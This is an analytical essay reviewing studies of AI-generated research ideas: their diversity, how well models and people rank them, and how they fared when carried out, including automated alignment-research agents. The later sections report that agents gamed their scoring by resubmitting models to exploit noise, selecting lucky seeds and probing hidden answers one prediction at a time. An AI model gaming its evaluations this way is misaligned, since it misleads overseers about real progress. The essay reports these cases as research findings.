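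So the model had in effect made 200 draws instead of 4,000. If the value of ideas follows a power law with α = 1.5, the best of 200 draws is worth about a seventh as much as the best of 4,000, and with α = 3 a bit more than a third as much. The true loss is probably smaller, because two drafts of the same idea can differ in their experimental plans. The count of 200 also depends on the threshold of 0.8, which Si and colleagues chose by looking at examples.

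Duplicates can also fill a shortlist with versions of one high-scoring idea, which is another reason to group similar proposals before choosing which to test.

More recent studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, studied ideas for consumer products and found no plateau between 100 and 1,000 ideas. The larger sets covered nearly as much of the range of possible products as people's ideas did, though the models still had difficulty reaching some areas that people explored. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones. Combining ideas from several companies' models also increased variety, as did giving the model randomly chosen personas or design constraints.

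Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*) extracted an unsolved puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 AI models propose hypotheses. The 19 ordinary chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The other seven, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, proposed hypotheses as varied as the preprint authors' own.

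Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, reached a more negative conclusion from 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. They combined five language models with five agent frameworks, which are programs that guide a model through steps such as searching the literature and criticising its own drafts. Each run started from five related papers. Within a research area, the average distance between AI ideas was 7.5% smaller than between human papers. The gap was about 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4; the other four models were fairly small open ones.

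These results are easier to reconcile given that Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses from several reasoning models, while Tang and Yang ran the same models repeatedly. A laboratory that uses one model for all its proposals is closer to the situation Tang and Yang studied. Using several models would make its proposals only somewhat more varied. In Tang and Yang's data, the distance between ideas was 0.554 for AI ideas overall, 0.570 for ideas from different models, and 0.599 for human papers, so mixing models closes about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers.

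### Old questions, new methods

AI ideas also stay close to the papers they start from. Tang and Yang compared them with later human papers that cited at least one of the same starting papers. The average distance from the starting papers was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for the human papers. This comparison somewhat favours the human papers, since a paper can cite another in passing and be about something else, while the models were told to build on all five starting papers.

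Only 10.5% of the AI ideas contained a research question missing from the starting papers, but 90.4% contained a new method. New questions were considerably more common in sociology and business.

This could make filtering less useful, because proposals about the same problem don't differ in how important that problem is. Suppose the choice of problem accounts for half of the variance in log value, and σ is 1.5 in a pool that covers many problems. Then σ is only 1.06 in a pool about one problem. A filter with ρ = 0.6 that keeps the top 10% selects proposals worth, on average, 2.6 times the pool's mean, compared with 3.5 times in the varied pool. A laboratory may therefore gain more by giving the model a wider range of questions than by asking for more answers to the same one.

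AI-generated proposals almost never include null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect doesn't exist. Bao and colleagues found that human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that such claims are rare in the models' training data because journals seldom publish negative results. Filtering can't add the missing ideas, because it only chooses among those a model has generated.

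### How AI ideas compare with people's

Si and colleagues also compared AI ideas with human ones. They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and matched these by topic with the 49 AI ideas that a model had ranked highest. Si picked a third set of 49 ideas by hand from the AI pool. A model rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

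| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by a model | AI ideas, ranked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three analyses. The model-ranked ideas had no significant lead in overall score. Si and the model chose from the same pool, but only 17 ideas were in both sets, and Si's picks scored about half a point higher overall. This suggests that a better filter can improve the results without changing the generator, though the evidence rests on one person's choices.

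The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. If value is heavy-tailed, a researcher's typical idea is weak evidence of how valuable their best ideas are.

The reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). An idea that sounded original could therefore score well even if the reviewer doubted it was feasible. The next section covers researchers' attempts to carry out the ideas.

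Terwiesch and colleagues found a much larger AI advantage. They compared ideas from GPT-4, now an old model, with ideas from students on a product design course. The task was to invent a product for college students that would sell for less than $50, and potential customers rated each idea by how likely they would be to buy it. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10%. Having an AI rephrase the students' ideas made no meaningful difference to their ratings, so the advantage didn't come from better writing.

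This result probably doesn't carry over to research. A customer can tell quickly whether a product sounds appealing, while the value of a research proposal depends on whether the method works, which nobody knows yet. The students were also less experienced than the researchers in the other studies. Even for products, people who say they would buy something don't always buy it.

In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) found that human ideas scored higher than AI ideas. It compared 912 papers produced entirely by AI systems with 41 human papers from two leading journals. A model summarised each paper's idea in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions to predict how prestigious a journal an idea could reach, then scored the summaries. They gave the human ideas an average probability of 47% of being "exceptional", compared with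 16.5% for the AI ideas, a difference of 2.23 standard deviations. About 74% of the AI papers and 24% of the human papers used the same research design, which compares changes over time between a group affected by a policy and a group that wasn't.

Li attributes 71% of the overall gap in quality to ideas and 29% to execution. This split matches the ratio of the two standardised gaps (2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution), so it depends on how noisy each measure is, and I wouldn't put much weight on it. The comparison is also uneven, because the human papers had passed a demanding selection process at the journals and the AI papers had not. One of the two scoring models rated 23% of the AI ideas (about 209) as exceptional, compared with 30 ideas from the human papers. If even a fraction of those AI ratings were right, the AI pool would contain plenty of good ideas, and the difficulty would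 be finding them.

Tang and Yang estimated the impact of AI ideas from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. By this measure, AI ideas scored 21% lower than later human papers on the same topics. The gap was 13% to 17% for each agent framework taken separately, and GPT-5.4 showed no gap. The estimate is weak evidence about any single idea, since it correlates at only about 0.16 with a paper's own citations. The study also scored AI ideas by an average over similar papers but human papers by their actual citations. If papers that build on the starting papers get more citations than others in the area, this alone could produce a gap.

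### A ranker that worked on papers but not on proposals

To choose a model to rank their AI-generated ideas, Si and colleagues tested several on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to the ICLR conference. They rewrote the papers as proposals, paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and had each model pick the accepted paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71% of the time, so they used it.

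The ranker did much worse on the new ideas. Si and colleagues took the top and bottom quarters of ideas by reviewer score, and the ranker placed only 53.3% of them in the correct group. A published automatic paper-reviewing system placed 43.3% correctly, which is worse than guessing. A ranker that seems reliable on finished papers can therefore be almost useless on untested ideas.

The reviewers didn't do much better. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, one group's scores predicted the other's top and bottom quarters only 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of the ICLR papers. If the scores are normally distributed, 56.1% implies a correlation of roughly 0.12 between the two groups. Even a perfect judge couldn't match scores this noisy very often, so some of the ranker's apparent failure is due to the reviewers.

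### TASTE: judging AI safety proposals

Baig and colleagues tried to overcome this noise in TASTE, their benchmark of AI safety proposals. They began with 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to them. The same model then wrote 80 draft proposals for each question, in batches of four. A model grader kept the best draft in each batch, leaving 20 per question. With some human feedback, an AI agent chose three of these, partly by how closely they resembled the human-written proposals. A model then wrote ten polished versions of each and picked the best.

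This produced 135 proposals for 45 questions, so the researchers who rated them saw fewer than 4% of the drafts. Baig and colleagues think that favouring drafts that resembled human proposals improved quality but reduced novelty.

The raters were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them rated the three proposals for each question on a scale from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). About half of all ratings were 1 or 2, and only 2% were 5.

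At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another for the same question, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised ratings only with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so people who had persuaded each other didn't count as agreeing. Agreement was 68% among ratings that a researcher had marked as "strong" confidence.

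Across all levels of confidence, discussion didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterward, slightly lower than before. Among strong-confidence ratings, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but there were only about 60 comparisons after discussion, so chance could explain the difference. Discussion may have mainly helped researchers judge when they were right.

A model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading and a literature search could prevent many of these. But more careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

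For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions, and each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Based on the study's schedule, the rating and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per pair.

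Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from two people. For the 50 pairs that one other researcher had rated in full, they report 83% agreement. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the preferred choice 60% of the time.

The table converts these figures to correlations with the earlier formula for pairwise accuracy.

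| Comparison | Agreement | Correlation from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, first round | 53% | 0.09 |
| Two researchers, after discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers, the 92 clear pairs | 77% | 0.75 |
| Fable 5, the 92 clear pairs | 60% | 0.31 |

The correlations for the 92 pairs are too high, because these pairs were unusually clear. Judging by the distribution of all the ratings, only about a quarter of random pairs would be two or more points apart. After correcting for this, 77% agreement between researchers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42, and 60% agreement between the model and a researcher corresponds to about 0.15. The corrected figures still apply only to ratings that a researcher was strongly confident about.

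A model could score above 77%, because that figure is the rate at which one imperfect judge agrees with another. Given the correlation of 0.42 between researchers, a judge who knew their shared opinion exactly would agree with about 90% of the labels. However, two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model could score high partly by imitating those two.

All of these figures measure agreement with people's opinions. The benchmark has no results from carrying out the proposals, so we can't use it to measure how well researchers or models predict the proposals' true value, and a model that disagreed with the researchers could be right.

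### Is the best model better than chance?

With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, and Fable 5 scored 60%. This is the winner's curse again, although the models probably make similar mistakes, which would weaken the effect. The 19 models averaged 52%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. Four proposals appeared ten times each, and when Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing one of them, Fable 5 scored 62% on the remaining 52 pairs. But these tests all use the same small set of proposals, so they provide little independent evidence.

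The earlier filtering may also have made the test harder, because model graders had already removed most of the drafts, presumably including many with flaws that a model can easily see. Models might do better at judging unfiltered drafts. Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare proposals from their elaborate process with ones that Opus 4.6 wrote without it, and the researchers preferred each kind about half the time. But they agreed with each other only about half the time in this comparison too, so we can't tell from it whether the filtering worked.

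Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Many models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 ranked 69% of pairs correctly when the two proposals came from different questions, but only 31% when they came from the same question and the question was visible. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a laboratory that uses a model to choose the best of several answers to one question is making the same kind of comparison, and it can easily hide the question. Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so a laboratory should run each comparison in both orders.

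Asking models which proposal is more novel may work better than asking which is best. Baig and colleagues had five models compare each pair of proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' novelty comparisons correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, and their importance comparisons at only 0.07 to 0.23. But when the models chose an overall winner, their choices mostly followed importance and ignored novelty. Ranking proposals by the models' novelty comparisons alone would therefore have matched these researchers better. That doesn't show it would have found more valuable proposals, since Si and colleagues' reviewers also gave a lot of weight to novelty.

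In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked the two proposals they thought were best from 40 written by an AI system, and entered them in a real selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. The competing proposals were by professional researchers, and nobody noticed that a model had written these two. Two proposals are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that a proposal people carefully choose from a pool of 40 can still do badly.

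### Rejecting unsound proposals

A model might be able to remove flawed proposals even if it can't rank the good ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions by removing the results. A proposal counted as sound if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis. The labels came from ICLR's reviewers, and the benchmark left out papers that had middling scores or that reviewers disagreed about a lot.

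With ordinary instructions, 12 models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals but also rejected 64% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

The reviewers had seen the results of the experiments, so a model could have disagreed with them simply because it knew less. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models with ordinary instructions still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study doesn't show how well people do at this task.

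The table shows how much such a filter would improve a pool, depending on how many of its proposals are sound to begin with.

| Judge | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Sound share after filtering, if 50% before | Sound share after filtering, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary instructions | 92% | 74% | 55% | 12% |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 36% | 20% | 65% | 17% |
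| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 75% | 35% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 66% | 28% | 70% | 21% |

When sound proposals are rare, the best of these judges roughly doubles their share of the pool but also rejects a third of them. The average model with ordinary instructions changes the pool so little that it is hardly worth running. Strictness affected the models so differently that a laboratory would need to test its own model and instructions on proposals of known quality before relying on them.

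The models could detect obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the experiments with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model may therefore be useful for removing proposals that make no sense, even if it misses subtler problems. A judge that could search for related papers still approved 66% of the unsound proposals at its best setting.

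Soundness is also different from value. A sound proposal can test a trivial hypothesis, and an important proposal with a flawed design may need only a better control group. A judge that rejects two-thirds of the sound proposals could discard most of the pool's value, unless it is most likely to approve the most valuable ones.

### Judges that favour AI-written ideas

The study by Bao and colleagues had much more data than the others. They asked scientists who had written preprints to rate AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own research, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Three models then rated the hypotheses on the same scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

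The models gave nearly every hypothesis a score a little above the middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly changed this. A narrow range of scores can still rank hypotheses correctly, but it produces many ties and near-ties, so small errors can easily change the order.

Two of the models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. These gaps don't prove bias, because the scientists didn't rate the human hypotheses, and Si and colleagues' blind reviewers also found AI ideas more novel, though by only 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. A laboratory that let one of these models rank a mix of human and AI proposals by novelty would probably shortlist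 mostly AI proposals, whether or not they were better.

The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue an AI hypothesis, regardless of how they rated its quality. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers.

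### Training a model to judge

Training judges for the task makes them more accurate. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs, versions for biology and social science predicted the scientist's preference 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the criterion. Untrained models that compared two hypotheses directly did so 53% to 61% of the time.

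Bao and colleagues point out that this is better than the 61% agreement they found between independent reviewers of conference papers. However, those reviewers compared unrelated papers, while the model compared hypotheses about the same puzzle. It would be fairer to compare the model with a second scientist who rated the same hypotheses.

In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 19,670 pairs of ideas and tested it on more recent ones. Most of the ideas were from real papers that a model had rewritten as proposals without names. In one part of the test, the idea from an accepted paper counted as better. In another, the better idea came from a paper with at least twice as many citations per day as a similar paper on a related topic, so the judge was in effect forecasting impact.

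| Judge | Correct on review outcomes | Correct on citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, untrained for this task | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Best of 23 existing judges | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| Xin and colleagues' best trained judge | 67.8% | 72.4% |

The formula converts 72.4% to a correlation of 0.65, but Xin and colleagues left out pairs with similar citation counts. If log citations have a σ of 1.05, as they do within a typical field, the correlation across all pairs would be closer to 0.5. That is still higher than the estimated correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between peer reviewers' scores and later citations. But the judge saw descriptions that a model had written from finished papers, and authors usually describe their method after they know what worked, which is information that real proposals don't contain.

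The trained judge did less well at picking the best idea from a group. Given four ideas, it chose the best one about 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A laboratory that wants the best of several thousand proposals has a much harder task.

Xin and colleagues found that judges trained on a single measure of success didn't transfer well to others. SciJudge, a model for comparing research ideas, was the best of the 23 existing judges on citations but scored only 51.6% on review outcomes, barely better than guessing. A laboratory that trains a judge on citations may therefore get one that predicts little else well. Judges that searched the literature also kept rating already published ideas as novel.

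Training can also teach a judge to recognise whether a human or an AI wrote an idea. In 50 of the test pairs, two experts had chosen between a human idea and an AI idea. Six of eight general-purpose reward models agreed with the experts on fewer than a quarter of these pairs, while one version of Xin and colleagues' judge agreed on all of them. That version was trained partly on pairs of human and AI ideas, so it may simply have learned to spot the human one. This would not help a laboratory choose among proposals all written by AI, but the same judge also agreed with the experts on 91% of 50 pairs in which both ideas came from models. In many of those pairs, one idea came from a strong model and the other from a weak one, and choosing between them is probably easier than choosing among proposals from a single good model.

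## What happened when AI-generated ideas were carried out

Reviewers of a proposal can only guess how its experiments will turn out. Researchers have seldom checked these guesses against results, because carrying out an idea takes far longer than reviewing it.

### The ideation–execution gap

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study in which blind reviewers found AI ideas more novel than human ones. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea, without saying where it came from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and worked 103 hours each on average. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed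 the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, overall scores fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. The other scores for human ideas hardly changed, so reviewers probably applied a stricter overall standard to finished papers, which would have affected both groups. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. Human ideas scored higher in the end, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

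Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness before they were carried out, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. If that difference was luck, about half a point of the 1.88-point fall would have happened in any second review.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the rest. Reviewers considered the human and AI projects equally faithful to the original ideas, and the code equally good. In six AI projects, the participants used automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human raters, which made the results less convincing, but leaving out these six didn't change the conclusions. Si and colleagues found a more likely reason in the written reviews. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see when it hadn't and also noticed missing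 baselines and heavy computing requirements.

Execution changed the order of the AI ideas as well as lowering their scores. The change in order matters even to a laboratory that ranks only AI proposals, which would have lost nothing if every score had fallen by the same amount. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals that excited reviewers more before execution tended to excite them less than the others afterward.

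These correlations are very imprecise. Combining the two correlations for overall scores gives about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.33. This interval includes the 0.2 to 0.3 I estimated for the correlation between peer reviewers' scores and later citations. Even after allowing for noise in the final reviews, a true correlation much above 0.4 looks unlikely. These reviewers were therefore probably not good judges of the proposals, though their scores may have been somewhat informative.

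The study provides almost no evidence about exceptional ideas. A random sample of 24 ideas has only a 21% chance of containing one from the best 1%, and on a ten-point scale a revolutionary idea would score only two or three times as high as a mediocre one. AI ideas could be worse on average and still include the best ones if a laboratory generates enough of them. All the ideas were about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a model now more than two years old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of automated research, found no later results for this test.

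### Automated alignment researchers

Agents can now carry out their own ideas, at least where a computer can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten ways language models misbehave. The version on Anthropic's website has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits "well-characterized". That qualification is important because public benchmarks already existed for these failures.

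For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix a small open model. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closed, as a share of the whole gap. It combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

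For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea but couldn't see results or revise their ideas.

| Failure | Methods tried by agents | Gap closed by the best | Human ideas | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0% |
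| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | at most 68% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 151 | 79% | 3 | at most 15% |
| Jailbreaks (answering disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | none | |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 23%, but damaged general abilities |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | none | |
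| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | none | |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 221 | 26% | 4 | 12% |

The agents won all seven comparisons, but they had far more attempts. If every method and every human idea had been equally likely to be the best, the agents would still have won all seven about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues also warn that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

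The timing suggests that the human ideas were individually better than the agents' early attempts. The agents needed 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea for deception and 14.5 hours for jailbreaks. If they worked at an even pace, they had tried at least 33 and 46 methods by then, respectively. If each method had been as good as a human idea, six or seven would have had about an even chance of beating the best human idea. The agents' advantage therefore came from making many attempts and learning from the results.

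The AI agents' attempts are cheap. A full 48-hour run by five agents costs about $960, at about $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the computing for training. A researcher who spends eight hours on one idea costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

### Did the winning methods hold up?

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on this hidden benchmark and tested it further. The benefits of the chosen methods carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. Of these tests, Petri is the least prone to selection bias, because it was not used to choose the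 methods.

The selected methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, with drops of between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The check on general abilities could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the top-scoring method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three other teams, each using a single jailbreak benchmark, together trained and scored 453 methods. Their top-scoring methods were on average no better than the untrained model on benchmarks the teams had not used. A clear ranking of methods on one benchmark can therefore be useless for predicting how they will do on others.

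Chen and colleagues also ran larger experiments in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Only a few of these, such as deception and sycophancy, were among the ten failures in the table, while others, such as harassment, were new. In one experiment, on a model with 72 billion parameters, the agents submitted 227 trained models that received a score. Twelve had higher safety scores than the eventual winner, but all twelve refused too many harmless requests. A laboratory that kept the top 5% by safety score would have kept only models with this flaw. This is the problem of flawed proposals crowding out good ones, although here the flaw was fairly common and the researchers had added a check for it in advance.

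A monitor and a follow-up review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent deliberately exploited the noise in the scores by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score by chance. No cheating attempt won, and only one reached the top three for its failure.

### How unequal were the methods?

We can't use these scores to estimate how heavy-tailed the value of AI ideas is, because they can't exceed 100%. No method for deception could score more than 1.2 times as high as the winner, and none for sycophancy more than four times as high. An inexpensive method that fixed all ten failures in every model would score no higher on deception than one that fixed only deception in one small model. The scoring rule also distorts the bottom of the range, since a method that greatly improves three benchmarks but not a fourth gets zero.

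Within these limits, the best method was only slightly better than a good one. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took all the methods that had a positive score and had passed the check on general abilities, ranked them by benchmark score and ran the Petri audit on four. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Rank among the methods | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
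| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the middle method did as well as the winner. For prompt injection, it achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. If this pattern holds generally, a laboratory with such a benchmark needs only a light filter, because almost any method from the top half would be good enough. But eight methods are very little evidence, and Chen and colleagues point out that improvement above the middle may be too slow for this test to detect.

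### Human starting points and a novelty filter

A laboratory can also select ideas before the agents start. Chen and colleagues started 30 new teams with one human idea each and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. These teams began with more varied methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts as the agents settled on one type.

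All the agents had read published research by people and were free to abandon their starting idea, so this doesn't show that human ideas are worthless. But when attempts take this little effort, choosing the first idea carefully matters much less than it does for a project that takes a researcher months.

In another experiment, the researchers filtered proposals before execution. An agent could train a method only if a model with web search rated it above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was. The winning method scored higher for novelty with the filter than without it, at 64 versus 39 for sycophancy and 66 versus 42 for power seeking. The best human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. The filtered runs did at least as well on the benchmarks as the unfiltered ones.

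In the audits, the more novel method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking, but for sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than the untrained model. There was only one run for each failure, so we can't tell whether the filter helped on average. The filter rejected the agents' more predictable proposals, but they still found methods that scored well.

### The weak-to-strong researcher

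Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended task in an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

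In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Several quite different methods did well, scoring 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62, so success didn't depend on a single lucky idea. However, the agents could submit unlimited predictions and see each score, so the 0.97 is also the highest of many noisy results. Some agents tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting points for training), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

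As a stricter test, Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming. Both methods had been found using data on which chat responses people prefer. The best method worked on both new tasks, while the other worked only on mathematics. The researchers also used the method that had scored 0.78 to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted it badly, but the results together suggest that scores from small experiments overstate how well a method will work in new settings.

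Human guidance helped here, unlike the human ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues. Agents that were each given a different broad direction improved faster and ended with a higher score than agents with no direction, which soon converged on a few similar approaches. The two studies' results could differ because a broad direction leaves an agent free to react to results, while a detailed idea may not. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed.

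Wen and colleagues report in the project's development notes that agents made much less progress when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas were too similar, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents without a fixed list ran quick experiments to test an assumption and changed course when it failed. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that when experiments take only an hour or two, letting early results determine the next proposal may work better than choosing well from a long list of written proposals.

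### How many executed ideas succeed?

Published success rates for AI ideas range from less than 1% to 95%, mostly because researchers define success differently. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites DeepScientist, a system that generated about 5,000 distinct ideas, of which 21 (0.4%) led to real innovations. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a pilot that ran 100 ideas without human filtering, and two of the results passed an internal review. *DeepQuest* (2026) reports that three AI systems turned 76% to 95% of 42 hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease into scientific findings. But these findings included extensions of known results and a few rediscoveries, so these rates don't measure how many were valuable.

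The hypotheses in *DeepQuest* were also ranked before the analysis. For two of the systems, 90% and 80% of the ten highest-ranked hypotheses succeeded, compared with 79% and 76% of the full set. About eight of ten randomly chosen hypotheses would have succeeded, so this is very little evidence that the ranking worked.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, three AI models each proposed and ran 500 ideas for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The unmodified training method reached 48.0% accuracy. Each model's new algorithms averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, and its best new algorithm reached between 60.0% and 67.4%. The highest accuracy overall, 69.4%, came mostly from adjusting settings. In another task, training the best possible language model from scratch in 25 minutes, the average new algorithm again did worse than the unmodified method, but the best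 did clearly better.

Selection is worthwhile here because a laboratory that adopted a random idea would usually end up worse off, while one that could test them all would gain a lot. The ideas weren't independent, though, because later ones built on earlier successes. This step-by-step search clearly beat generating the same number of ideas all at once and keeping the best. The study didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models.

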